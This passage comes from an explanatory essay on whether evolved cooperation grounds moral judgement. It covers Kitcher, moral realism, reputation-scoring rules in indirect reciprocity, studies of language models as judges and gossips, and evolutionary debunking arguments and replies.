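Philip Kitcher's theory gives outsiders a better chance. It begins with the coalitions described earlier, in which a limited concern for others may have evolved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, this concern was unreliable and competed with strong selfish drives, so groups were always in danger of falling apart. Their members had to spend a lot of time making peace, as chimpanzees do by grooming one another for longer than hygiene requires. Rules, along with emotions such as guilt and resentment, later made this concern more dependable and allowed larger groups to form. Thousands of years of cultural change then produced the moral codes people have now.

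In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Kitcher concludes from this history that ethics is a kind of technology. Its original function was to remedy failures of altruism, in which people ignore what others want or need, and one code is better than another if it remedies these failures more successfully. On his view, moral progress resembles progress in medicine and doesn't require anyone to discover a moral truth first.

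Kitcher can explain what is wrong with the cartel better than Curry can. Collusion resolves the conflict between the sellers, but only because they ignore their customers' interests, which is a large-scale failure of altruism. A code that allowed this would fail to do part of what ethics is for, even though the sellers' arrangement is stable and reciprocal.

However, in Kitcher's account, ethics began in small bands whose members had to live together. The customers may live on another continent and never meet the sellers. If the function of ethics is only to keep a group from falling apart, the sellers might be a successful group. Kitcher favours extending ethical concern to everyone, and there is a practical case for this because people's interests are now so entangled. But the origin of ethics does not require it, since early codes may have served their groups well while permitting raids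 on neighbours.

Hume's question also applies to functions. A thumbscrew has a function, but knowing what it is gives nobody a reason to use one. Kitcher needs the further premise that remedying failures of altruism is worth doing. Most people already accept that premise, and he could fairly say that every ethical theory needs a starting premise. His theory then avoids the fallacy, but by relying on a value people already hold, and the history explains how they came to hold it.

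### Goodness as a discovery

Some moral realists think that Moore's argument doesn't rule out that goodness is a natural property. They point out that water is H2O, although "water" and "H2O" don't mean the same thing. Before chemists worked out water's composition, a competent speaker could have wondered whether water was H2O. That question was open in just the way Moore described, even though the answer was yes. An open question shows that two expressions differ in meaning, but they may still refer to the same thing.

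Goodness might then be a natural property that people discover through experience. In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), the philosopher Richard Boyd suggested that it is a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship, love and cooperation, along with whatever helps these goods support one another. Cooperation is only one part of the cluster. A realist of this kind doesn't have to say that anything is good because it evolved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even philosophers who think moral facts are natural facts have generally been wary of that claim.

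This reply escapes Moore's objection. It can also meet Hume's, because a discovery about what goodness is would supply the missing premise if people have reason to pursue what is good. To condemn the cartel, the realist must add that the relevant needs include those of the customers. Boyd's proposal makes this plausible, since the cartel gives two companies more profit while leaving many people with less of what they need. The realist still has to show that "good" refers to this cluster and not to a narrower one.

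The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued in the early 1990s that the comparison with water fails at this point. If people on a distant planet used the word "water" for a liquid that looks the same but has a different chemical composition, then in saying that water isn't H2O they would be talking about something else, not disagreeing with us. Now suppose that a community of sellers has always used the word "good" for whatever keeps sellers cooperating, and uses it to decide what to do and whom to praise. The comparison implies that when these sellers say high prices are good, they too are talking about something else, and their customers don't disagree with them. But the customers would surely think that they did disagree, and that the sellers were wrong.

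## Reputation scores as moral judgment

A tit-for-tat player responds only to what its own partner did, and the pricing programs responded only to prices in their own market. People also judge how strangers treat each other. Someone who sees a trader cheat another customer may think badly of the trader, warn friends and shop elsewhere. Models of indirect reciprocity include onlookers like this, so they give the best support in game theory for the claim that evolved cooperators make moral judgements.

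### Good marks and bad marks

The usual model is the donation game, in which strangers meet only once and one of them, the donor, can give up some of their own payoff to help the other, the recipient. Other players see what the donor did and mark the donor good or bad, and many players help only recipients with a good mark.

Observers use an assessment rule to choose the mark. In *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, Sigmund (2015) sorts these rules by the information they use. A first-order rule uses only the donor's action, a second-order rule also uses the recipient's mark, and a third-order rule adds the donor's previous mark.

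The simplest rule is image scoring, a first-order rule under which helping is always good and refusing is always bad. The table compares it with three second-order rules. *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin, 2019) describes all four as the most prominent in the literature. A "cheat" here is anyone with a bad mark.

| Assessment rule | Donor helps a good player | Donor refuses a good player | Donor helps a cheat | Donor refuses a cheat |
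|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Whether donors get a bad mark for refusing to help a cheat affects how stable cooperation is. Suppose helping takes 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient 5. Under image scoring, a donor who refuses a cheat saves 1 point but gets a bad mark, and loses 5 points if they need help before earning back a good mark, so helping the cheat is safer. Players who help everyone can therefore spread among those who refuse cheats, and cheats gain more as these players become more common. Sigmund finds that cooperation can last for a while in this model, but that random shocks eventually leave a population of constant defectors.

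Under simple standing or stern judging, a donor who refuses to help a cheat avoids losing 1 point and keeps a good reputation. The economist Robert Sugden proposed a rule of this kind in 1986.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa later searched all the third-order rules. Such a rule must judge the donor in eight situations, since the donor may be good or bad, the recipient may be good or bad, and the donor may help or refuse. That makes 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Only eight of them, now known as the "leading eight", can sustain cooperation when everyone uses them. Under all eight, a donor is marked good for helping a good recipient and bad for refusing one, and a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. The rules differ only in the three remaining situations, where a good donor helps a bad recipient, a bad donor helps a bad recipient, or a bad donor refuses a bad recipient.

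Simple standing and stern judging belong to the leading eight, but image scoring and shunning don't. According to *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, when mistakes are rare, a population that uses one of the eight cooperates almost fully, and a lone individual who departs from the rule does worse.

### Why it looks like moral judgement

Richard Alexander's claim that moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity is most plausible here. The observers have no part in the dispute, and they apply the same rule to everyone. Under the leading eight, they also judge refusing help as bad if the recipient is in good standing and acceptable if the recipient is a cheat, much as most people would distinguish turning away a neighbour in trouble from turning away a swindler. A tit-for-tat player can't draw this distinction, because it retaliates against any defection,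 including one that was itself a punishment.

Sigmund regards competition between assessment rules as competition between moral norms, but most models don't include it. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* points out that modellers usually impose one norm on the whole population, although experiments show that people's norms vary. The players then compete only through their strategies for acting on reputation scores. Because the modeller supplies the norm, which is the part of the model that most resembles moral judgement, its presence at the end is no evidence that it evolved.

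When Sigmund and Satoshi Uchida let simple standing compete with stern judging, neither had an advantage. Once they added players who always helped or always refused, the population ended up either with defectors alone or with a stable mixture of the two rules. So even where selection favours having some assessment rule, it may not favour one answer to whether helping a cheat is good.

### Disliking, prohibiting and condemning

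In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Joyce separates disliking an act from judging it prohibited. He imagines a community whose members all want to live in peace and have no wish to kill. They never do kill, but they could manage this without ever thinking that killing is forbidden. On Joyce's account, a moral judgement applies to people whatever they happen to want, and it implies that wrongdoers deserve something for what they did. (Belief in desert is also what some philosophers hope to discredit by pointing to its origin in reciprocity.)

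A bad mark in the donation game need not involve either idea. It resembles a credit rating. A bank may refuse a loan to someone who has defaulted, or overlook the default if there was a good reason for it, without anyone at the bank thinking the borrower did wrong. The second-order rules make the rating more sophisticated, but it is still only a guide to whom to deal with.

The psychologists DeScioli and Kurzban (2009) argue more broadly, in *Mysteries of morality*, that evolutionary theories have concentrated on conscience, which guides people's own conduct, rather than condemnation, which concerns the conduct of others. Explaining why people help relatives or return favours doesn't explain why they want to see strangers punished. DeScioli and Kurzban think researchers still need to explain why people care about wrongs that don't affect them, accept losses to punish the culprits, and think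 they should be impartial when they do.

Indirect reciprocity explains the first of these better than they acknowledge, because anyone who may have to deal with a stranger later benefits from knowing how that stranger treats others.

Reputation scoring accounts less well for punishment. In the donation game, a player keeps more by refusing to help a cheat than by helping, whereas real punishers often take risks. DeScioli and Kurzban cite a study of the Gebusi of New Guinea that recorded 82 executions of people accused of sorcery. The dead person's relatives killed 5 per cent of the executioners in revenge. Reputation probably explains part of this willingness to punish. In an experiment that Kurzban and DeScioli ran with Erin O'Brien, participants could pay to punish someone who had betrayed another player's trust. They spent an average of $3.17 when they knew they would have to announce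 their decision, and about a third as much, $1.06, when they were anonymous and had no reputation to gain.

Players in the models are impartial by default, because they have no friends or relatives. Real people have to make sacrifices to be impartial. A reciprocator ought to side with partners who have been useful, yet 55 per cent of US soldiers in one survey claimed they would report a member of their own unit for needless violence against foreign civilians. Some may have overstated their impartiality to flatter themselves, but that would mean they thought impartiality was admirable, and the donation game doesn't explain why they would think so.

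A theory of reputation for helping can explain only part of moral judgment. People also condemn acts that have little to do with helpfulness, such as consensual incest or eating forbidden food. Most people think it is wrong to push one man off a footbridge to save five others from a runaway trolley, although an observer who only added up benefits would approve.

DeScioli and Kurzban suggest that conscience evolved partly as a defence: people anticipate what others will condemn and avoid doing it. This fits indirect reciprocity quite well, since players whom others score have reason to anticipate how their actions will be scored. But the account assumes that people condemn one another without explaining why, and DeScioli and Kurzban say that the function of condemnation remains a mystery.

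### Fish and infants

Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger "client" fish. They can also cheat by biting off the client's mucus. *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* (Binning, Rey and colleagues, 2017) reports that cleaners from reefs with many cleaners and clients generally cooperate more when other clients are watching. *The Origin of Social Evaluation, Social Eavesdropping, Reputation Formation, Image Scoring* (Abdai and Miklósi, 2016) reviews work in which clients preferred a cleaner they had seen cooperating to one they had not seen with a client.

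Some cleaner fish even stroke small resident clients, which attracts onlookers, and then bite the onlookers. If keeping track of reputations were enough for moral judgement, client fish would be moral judges and these cleaners would be hypocrites. Hardly anyone believes that, so moral judgement must require something more.

Moral judgement may begin with the step from first-order to second-order assessment, when observers can tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one. The fish seem to do only image scoring, but human infants take this step very early. Abdai and Miklósi describe a puppet show in which one puppet struggles to open a box, and another either helps or slams it shut. The helper or the slammer then drops a ball, which one new puppet returns and another takes away. Five-month-olds preferred the puppet that returned the ball, whoever had dropped it. When the slammer had dropped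 it, eight-month-olds preferred the puppet that took it away, which roughly matches stern judging.

An eight-month-old who reaches for one puppet instead of another shows a preference, which is all that Joyce's peaceful community had. It would be rash to conclude that the infant thinks slamming boxes is prohibited. According to Sigmund, many adults in reputation experiments seem content with first-order assessment, perhaps because higher-order assessment takes more effort. Those adults are still capable of moral judgement, so the order of the assessment rule can't be what distinguishes moral judgement.

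### What the donor believed

Modellers have tried to make the observers more like real judges. One attempt began with the technical problem that in the simplest models everyone agrees on everyone's reputation score, whereas real people see different things and hold different opinions.

Sigmund gives a rough calculation of the effect. Let h be the chance that one player thinks well of another, and let ε be the chance that a donor who means to help fails to do so. Treat the players' opinions as independent, which is nearly true if each sees only a few interactions. Under simple standing, an observer approves of any help, and approves of a refusal if the observer thinks the recipient is a cheat. In the long run,

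h = (1 − ε)h + [1 − (1 − ε)h](1 − h),

and the solution is h = 1/(1 + √ε). If 1 per cent of intended help fails, players think well of each other about 91 per cent of the time.

Under stern judging, the observer approves of help only when the observer thinks well of the recipient. The first term becomes (1 − ε)h², and the solution is h = 1/2 however small ε is, which is no better than tossing a coin. When observers disagree about a recipient, they also disagree about the donor, and then about whoever deals with the donor.

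Radzvilavicius and colleagues proposed that observers should sometimes ask what the donor thought of the recipient. They call the probability of doing so "empathy". If observers always use the donor's view of the recipient, a stern judge disapproves only when a donor fails to help someone the donor thinks well of. The equation becomes h = (1 − ε)h + (1 − h), so h = 1/(1 + ε), or about 99 per cent with the same rate of failure. In their simulations, which also included mistaken observations, cooperation could rise from almost none to almost complete as empathy increased. Empathy could also spread through the population by imitation.

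This captures part of moral judgement, since a fair judge takes into account an excuse such as "I thought he was a swindler." But the empathy in the model is only a choice between two opinions of the recipient, and it doesn't require the observer to care about anyone. An insurance investigator does the same when deciding whether a claimant made an honest mistake. The model also lets observers use the donor's actual opinion, whereas a real donor who doesn't want to help can easily pretend to have a low opinion of the recipient.

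### What the donor meant to do

In all these models, a donor who tries to help and fails gets the same mark as one who refused. People usually treat the two differently. Gibson (2026), in *Intention-Sensitivity in the Evolution of Moral Responsibility Judgment*, argues that people have done so since they first held each other responsible, because the ability to detect intentions was already available and would have been useful.

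Chimpanzees were much less likely to get upset with an experimenter who accidentally dropped a grape while offering it than with one who pulled it away. The ability to tell accidents from deliberate acts therefore probably existed before the human and chimpanzee lines split about six million years ago.

Judging people by their intentions was useful for choosing partners. A hunter whose spear hits a companion by accident is a safer partner than one who aimed at him. A scavenger who shares his meat only because he can't defend it will probably keep the next carcass if he gets the chance. In both cases the intention predicts future behaviour better than the outcome does. Earlier accounts emphasised punishment, which raises the problem of why anyone would punish others when doing so leaves the punisher worse off. Gibson largely avoids this problem, because choosing a good partner benefits the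 person who chooses.

Gibson accepts that a capacity's being available and useful may be only weak evidence that people used it. Studies of adults among the Yasawa of Fiji, the Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia and Angola also provide contrary evidence, because their moral judgements depend little on intention. Gibson replies that infants elsewhere prefer a puppet that harmed by accident to one that tried to harm and failed, so these cultures may teach people to disregard a distinction they were born ready to make. Studies of infants in those societies could settle the matter.

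Even if Gibson is right about the history, choosing partners is not the same as blaming them. People avoid hunting with someone clumsy, but they don't think clumsiness is wicked. Gibson cites work by the psychologist Fiery Cushman that strengthens this objection. People rely mainly on intention when they judge someone's character, but much less when they judge whether the person deserves punishment. Partner choice explains judgements of character well, but it is less able to explain desert, the part of moral judgement that Joyce thought a mere preference leaves out.

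### Language models as judges

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 language models for the same verdicts. Each of the 43,200 prompts described one person helping or refusing another, gave the recipient's existing mark, and asked the model to mark the first person good or bad. Nearly all the models approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them, but they disagreed about how to judge people who helped or refused bad recipients. Most model families moved from image scoring towards simple standing in their newer and larger versions, and one model, Llama 3.3 70B, came close to stern judging.

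Pires and colleagues then simulated populations that used these verdicts. Llama's verdicts produced the most cooperation when all players shared one set of reputations, and almost none when each player kept a separate set, as the calculation above would suggest. The verdicts of nearly all the models also shifted with the gender and cultural background suggested by the characters' names, and shifted more with the topic. This is evidence against their impartiality, though human judges might not do better.

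In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (April 2026), Wei, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, on a three-player game. Each player decides whether to pay 1 into a common pot, which grows by some factor before the three share it equally. They had found that under all the most robust cooperative norms in this game, players should contribute if both of the others are good, and a good player should contribute nothing if exactly one of the others is bad.

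The researchers called the two actions X and Y, to keep the words "cooperate" and "defect" from influencing the answers, and ran each case 50 times. By default, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of not contributing, almost regardless of anyone's reputation, which is close to image scoring. When the researchers added advice based on the leading eight, or explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free riders, the models became more willing to approve of withholding a contribution from two bad players. When only one player was bad, they approved of withholding it in a minority of cases.

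Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving to be reliable judges. That follows if the purpose of judging is to keep free riders out. It is less convincing as a moral criticism, because a player who refuses to contribute when one of the others is bad also deprives the good one. If the pot doubles, the good player loses 2/3 with each refusal. Someone could reasonably object to this, just as Philipps objected to killing the rabbits to starve the foxes. This objection may not explain the models' verdicts. The added advice concerned encounters with a single bad player, so perhaps it was easier to apply when all the others were bad. Even so, a verdict that makes cooperation less stable isn't necessarily a moral mistake.

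The tests show which assessment rule a model's answers resemble, and that a few sentences of advice can change it. This matters if people ask such models to rate sellers, tenants or other models. But the results are weak evidence that the models regard anything as prohibited. The researchers asked for one of two labels, so even a model with no view about right and wrong had to choose one, and it could choose sensibly by following patterns in human writing.

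### Language models as gossips

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language models play the donation game. They told each model to maximise its own long-term payoff, and no pair met twice. After each round, the recipient could write whatever it wanted about the donor and send it to everyone, in one of five tones from praise to criticism.

In a game with no fixed end, the four models designed for reasoning never helped anyone without gossip, but helped in 69 to 100 per cent of rounds when gossip was allowed. The agents gave less and less help to a player who always refused, and most models did better than a pair of newcomers who falsely praised each other and slandered the rest. Replacing the gossip with a 1 or 0 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents had been told which number was good, and even then several models did worse than with words.

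The reasoning models mostly criticised donors who refused to help, while the ordinary chat models mostly described the refusal neutrally. The criticism came from the player who had just gone without help, so it was closer to a victim's complaint than to the disinterested condemnation that puzzled DeScioli and Kurzban. It was also useful to agents instructed to look after themselves. The reasoning models helped less when future payoffs counted for little, and when the game had a known last round, they mostly refused to help even when players could gossip.

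Whether language models cooperate from moral motives is a separate question, but their gossip could be better evidence about judgement if it served no purpose. For example, an agent might see one agent refuse another in the final round, when no message could change what anyone did. People often condemn a wrong when it is too late to prevent it or to gain from saying so. If the agent also condemned the refusal, self-interest would be a poor explanation, though the agent might only be imitating how people write about cheats.

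## Debunking the belief that favours should be returned

Even if evolved cooperators do make moral judgements, they may have no good reason to think those judgements are true. A woman whose neighbour gave up a Saturday to help her move house will probably believe that she ought to help him when he moves. Models of reciprocity suggest that people believe such things because ancestors who returned favours kept their cooperative partners and left more descendants. But that explanation includes no claim about whether people really ought to return favours, so she might wonder whether she would believe she ought to help him even if that were false.

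To debunk a belief is to argue that it loses its justification because its causes had nothing to do with its truth. Hume's objection to moving from "is" to "ought" counts against anyone who infers from the evolution of reciprocity that people ought to reciprocate. Debunkers instead use the evolution of reciprocity to cast doubt on people's existing belief that favours should be returned.

Debunking arguments usually target moral realism. Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, defines this as the view that sincere moral judgements express beliefs, that some of these beliefs are true, and that nobody's attitudes, even those of idealised people, make them true. For a realist, the woman's debt to her neighbour is a fact that she and everyone else could be wrong about.

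### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, lists the belief that favours should be returned among six judgements that people tend to make across times and cultures. Another is that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. She then reverses each judgement. People could think, without contradiction, that kindness is a reason to harm whoever showed it, but they would soon have no one to cooperate with.

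Applied to favours, her argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection strongly influenced what people value, including their belief that they ought to return favours.
2. If realism is true, whether people ought to return favours doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.
3. Selection's influence either had some relation to moral truths of this kind or had none.
4. If it had none, our moral beliefs could be true only by luck, and many or most of them are probably false.
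5. If it had some, selection must have favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths.
6. There is a better scientific explanation, which is that these beliefs made our ancestors act in ways that helped them reproduce, whether or not the beliefs were true.
7. Realists must therefore accept either widespread moral error or bad science.

Street concludes that we should give up realism. She doesn't conclude that we should stop returning favours.

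The first premise is more modest than it looks. Street thinks people inherited a basic tendency to feel that being helped calls for helping in return, rather than the belief that one ought to help those who help. Chimpanzees seem to share this tendency, and she thinks it shaped what people came to believe once they could reflect and talk. She presents this evolutionary story as a hypothesis and asks what would follow if it were roughly right.

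One reply to the fourth premise is that people can correct the moral beliefs selection gave them. Street compares selection's influence to wind and tides pushing a boat bound for Bermuda, but a sailor with a compass can steer. For example, a mayor who feels she owes a builder a favour can decide on reflection that she shouldn't repay him with a public contract. Street answers that reflection always tests some moral beliefs against others. The mayor relies on her belief that officials should be impartial. If selection or some other irrelevant cause also produced that belief, she is using one unreliable belief to check another.

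Reflection may have a better source in general intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the possibility that people use it to reach some moral beliefs, much as they reach beliefs in physics, which selection didn't supply. Street replies that an ability to grasp moral truths would have to be highly specialised, and so is as unlikely as the human eye to be an accidental by-product of something else. Her reply assumes too much, because a realist could say that moral insight needs only ordinary reasoning. But that reasoning needs premises, and the realist still has to explain where reliable moral premises came from.

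The argument depends mostly on its sixth premise. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that selection may have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. Street calls this the tracking account. On her alternative, the adaptive link account, the belief about favours works rather like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. It links being helped to a response that tended to benefit the person who made it.

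She gives three reasons for preferring this explanation. It is simpler, since it doesn't require moral truths to exist. It is clearer, because we can see how a creature benefits from noticing a predator, but not how it would benefit from noticing a duty. And it explains more, including why people tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Hardly any realist would say that selection produced that tendency because outsiders really do matter less.

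The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates Street's point. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is the best reply to tit for tat when the chance of another round is at least 2/3. That condition depends on the payoffs and the chance of meeting again, and it would be the same if nobody had ever owed anybody anything. A reciprocator does need some true beliefs, above all about who has helped. Street accepts this, which is why her argument doesn't threaten ordinary factual beliefs. For example, the best explanation of why our ancestors came to believe in predators includes the fact that there were predators.

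Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to tracking theories, which hold that our moral beliefs evolved to track moral facts, fail. These theories are easiest to defend if moral facts are natural facts that could have affected our ancestors, and some philosophers have proposed that they are facts about cooperation.

### Joyce's version and the hive-bees

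Street's argument is about the content of moral beliefs. In *The Evolution of Morality*, Joyce asks why people make moral judgements at all, when they could simply want to cooperate or see that it benefits them.

Joyce answers that desire and calculation don't reliably lead people to cooperate. If the chance of another round is 0.9, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player earns 30 points on average, while constant defection earns 14. But the defector leads by 5 points to 3 after the first round, and people often give in to an immediate gain even when they know better. Someone who thinks cheating is forbidden, and would feel guilty about it, is less likely to give in. Joyce suggests that selection favoured moral judgement because it strengthened people's resolve in this way.

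The belief would serve this function whether or not anything is really forbidden. Joyce concludes that moral beliefs are unjustified. Street is less sceptical, since she thinks many of them are true once we understand moral truth differently.

Wiegman and Dale adapt an example from Joyce that shows how such an argument is supposed to work. You are convinced that your friend Monica is a robot. You then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Monica might still be a robot, but you no longer have any reason to think so. Philosophers call this kind of discovery an undercutting defeater, because it removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false.

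Darwin's example of people who evolved like hive-bees makes the worry more vivid. He thought that they would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, that mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and that nobody would think of interfering. These people might not believe in returning favours either. Workers in a hive help one another because they are closely related, so feeding a sister is worthwhile even if no favour is owed. If humans had evolved like that, they might be baffled by our sense that we owe a neighbour a Saturday's help.

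A realist can say that the hive-bee people would be mistaken, or that their different needs would give them different duties, and either could be true. But they would feel as certain as we do, for the same kind of reason, so our certainty is poor evidence that selection led us to the truth and would have led them away from it.

### A worked example from reputation models

Most debunkers sketch the evolutionary history in a few lines. Wiegman and Dale (2024), in *The co-evolution of virtue and desert*, try to do better by using models of indirect reciprocity to debunk two particular intuitions.

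The intuitions come from a theory by the philosopher Thomas Hurka. He starts with goods such as pleasure and knowledge. He defines virtue as loving what is good and hating what is bad, and holds that it is also good in itself. He then adds desert, the idea that it is good in itself when virtuous people are happy and when vicious people suffer. An older thought experiment by W. D. Ross supports this last step. It compares two worlds with equal amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In the first, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the second the reverse is true. Nearly everyone thinks the first world is better, although adding up pleasures and virtues can't explain why.

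Wiegman and Dale think the leading eight assessment rules can explain the intuition that virtue and desert are good in themselves. They compare the good and bad marks that observers give under these rules to judgements of virtue, and the players' choice of whom to help to judgements of desert. A player who follows such a strategy doesn't work out what each act of help will achieve. Creatures that evolved to play this way would therefore care about virtue and desert for their own sakes, even though the tendency to care spread because of its effects. If so, the intuition is no evidence that virtue and desert are good in themselves.

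They also cite evidence that the tendency appears early. In one experiment, ten-month-old infants watched someone share out strawberries unfairly. The infants looked longer, a sign of surprise, when that person later received a reward.

The same explanation would account for why the woman may feel, out of gratitude, that she owes her neighbour a Saturday even if he is emigrating and will never help her again. She would be free to forget him if her strategy were to weigh up the benefits each time, but not if it were simply to treat helpful people well.

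This account has gaps. In the original search for the leading eight, as in most reputation models, the modellers supplied the assessment rule, so its success doesn't show that selection produced it. The match with Hurka's theory is also looser than it seems. For Hurka, virtue depends on what people love and hate, but observers in the models see only who helped whom, so a donor who helps only to get a good mark still gets one.

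Wiegman and Dale argue that the tendency to value virtue can't be evidence that virtue is good in itself, because the tendency spread through its effects. But people also evolved to hate pain because hating it helped them avoid injury and survive, and it would be odd to conclude that agony is bad only because of what it leads to. To debunk the intuition about virtue, Wiegman and Dale need to add that selection favoured it regardless of whether virtue has real value, as Street argues about moral beliefs in general.

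They want to keep their argument narrower than hers. They say they needn't worry about debunking everything, because their empirical case covers only virtue and desert. Yet evolution can explain at least as easily why people value pleasure, and if evolutionary explanations discredit beliefs about value, they also discredit the belief that pleasure is valuable.

### Replies that use a third factor

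Street says that realists who see a relation between selection and moral truth must claim that selection tracked the truth. Several philosophers have pointed out that the two could be related without either causing the other if a third factor explains both, as hot weather explains both ice-cream sales and sunburn. According to this third-factor reply, something good, such as cooperation, both shaped our moral beliefs and makes many of them true.

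The philosopher Kevin Brosnan's version suits the belief about favours best, because his third factor is cooperation and the well-being it brings. It can be set out like this:

1. Ancestors who believed that they ought to return favours were more likely to return them.
2. Returning favours kept cooperation going, which helped them survive and reproduce, so the belief spread.
3. Cooperation also tends to make people's lives go better.
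4. People have a moral reason to do what makes lives go better.
5. The belief that people ought to return favours therefore tends to be true, and it is no coincidence that selection favoured it.

On this account, our ancestors noticed who had helped them but didn't have to detect a moral truth. The moral claim in step 4 links the fact that someone helped them to the conclusion that they should return the favour.

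Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, calls his explanation a pre-established harmony. According to the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), Enoch's third factor is survival. Selection pushed our ancestors towards beliefs that helped them survive, and if survival is generally good, it also pushed them towards beliefs that were often true.

According to Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Erik Wielenberg relies on wide agreement that if rights exist, any creature with certain mental faculties has them. A creature needs such faculties to believe that it has rights, so if rights exist, any creature that believes it has rights is correct.

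Skarsaune argues in *Darwin and Moral Realism* that selection made our ancestors enjoy things that helped them reproduce, such as nourishing food and their children's welfare, and that people came to value what they enjoyed. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, many of the things they valued became good because selection had made them pleasant.

| | Third factor | Moral truth it relies on | What it does for the belief about favours |
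|---|---|---|---|
| Brosnan | Cooperation and well-being | Well-being is good | Supports it where returning favours improves lives |
| Enoch | Survival | Survival is generally good | Supports it where returning favours helps people survive |
| Wielenberg | Certain mental faculties | Creatures with these faculties have rights, if anything does | Supports it only if helpers have a right to a return |
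| Skarsaune | Pleasure | Pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad | Leaves it out |

Wielenberg's neat reply hardly helps here. A favour differs from a loan because the helper has no right to be repaid. A neighbour who gave up a Saturday to help and later demanded one in return would be turning the favour into a loan.

Skarsaune deliberately leaves out reciprocity. He thinks it influences people's beliefs much less than pleasure and pain do, and cites a passage in Luke's gospel as evidence that Christian ethics rejects it. The passage does reject answering harm with harm, but it also says that even sinners do good to those who do good to them, which makes returning favours the least anyone can expect. So the belief that favours should be returned may be more deeply held than he allows.

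Another strength of Skarsaune's reply is that it doesn't require him to show that pleasure is good. If pleasure isn't usually good and pain isn't usually bad, he says, then many of our beliefs about value are false, and realists can admit this without weakening their position. Street had tried to block this use of pain by arguing that a sensation counts as pain only if the sufferer dislikes it, so its badness depends on an attitude. Skarsaune answers that realists such as Parfit never denied this. They hold that pain would be bad whatever anyone believed about it, and its badness can still depend on what people dislike.

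### Moral facts as facts about cooperation

Other realists tie moral truth more closely to what our ancestors could detect. David Copp holds that a moral code is correct for a society if living by it would best enable the society to meet its needs, which include cooperation among its members. Selection favoured people whose beliefs helped them live together, so it would have pushed their beliefs roughly towards the correct code. Copp calls this quasi-tracking.

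Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser suggest that moral facts are facts about cooperation and the practices that support or undermine it. They claim to vindicate only one important strand of what people call moral, which includes the belief that favours should be returned. Someone who misjudged which practices keep partners loyal would lose those partners. This answers Street's complaint that nobody can say how detecting moral truths would have helped.

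Street replies that even if our ancestors did track what supports cooperation, realists of this kind must still show that what supports cooperation is what people ought to do, whatever anyone's attitudes were. We can judge that only by consulting our moral beliefs, which selection would also have influenced. Selection certainly didn't favour ancestors for having the right theory of what goodness is. Her reply seems correct, so these realists still need the kind of premise that Moore's question put in doubt.

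### Assuming what is in question

Every reply in the table relies on a moral truth, and critics object that this assumes what the debunker has called into doubt. For example, a philosopher among the hive-bee people could argue that their belief that they should kill their brothers spread because it helped colonies survive, that the survival of the colony is good, and that the belief therefore tends to be true. If every species can defend its own morality in this way, the defence gives little support to any of them.

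Realists answer that nobody can show any faculty to be reliable without using it. A biologist who explains why human eyesight is fairly accurate relies on what she and other people have seen. If this reliance is acceptable for sight, they say, it should be acceptable for moral judgement.

The comparison is fair up to a point. The biologist's explanation is impressive because it could have shown that sight is unreliable. Scientists who trusted their eyes also discovered optical illusions and the blind spot, and they can check what they see by touch. A third-factor reply can fail too. If people had turned out to believe in returning favours because doing so makes everyone miserable, nobody could have defended the belief by appeal to well-being. But this is a weaker test, since there is no separate way to check the standard of well-being.

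The debunker can also appeal again to the pill that made you believe Monica is a robot. You couldn't restore your trust in that belief by reasoning that she is a robot, that the pill made you believe so, and that the pill therefore produces true beliefs. When you have specific evidence that a source is unreliable, you have to set aside the beliefs that came from it while you assess it. A realist who defends the belief about favours by appeal to well-being is less circular, because she uses one moral belief to support another, but both beliefs come from the same suspect source.

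The philosopher Katia Vavova points out that if a person must set aside every moral belief, the debunker is in difficulty too. Someone who has no idea what is right or wrong can't tell whether selection was likely to miss it. For all she knows, the moral truth might be that people ought to have as many descendants as possible. The claim that selection would mislead us seems obvious only because we already have views about what is right.

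Third-factor replies therefore work as a defence for people who have no other reason to doubt that well-being is good. Such people can accept the evolutionary story and keep most of their moral beliefs without believing in an enormous coincidence. The replies don't help someone who has suspended judgement about all of morality, and the hive-bee philosopher could use them equally well.

### Favours within the group

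The choice of third factor matters a lot when outsiders are involved. Street suggests that people tend to favour their own group because its members were more likely to be relatives or to reciprocate. Suppose a raid brings one village food that keeps ten of its people alive, but leaves twenty people in the next village to starve. Selection could easily favour believing that such raids are permissible. If the third factor is the survival of those who hold the belief, it supports the raid just as much as it supports returning favours. Enoch can avoid this by counting everyone's survival, and Brosnan by counting everyone's well-being, but then selection pushed people only partly towards true moral beliefs.

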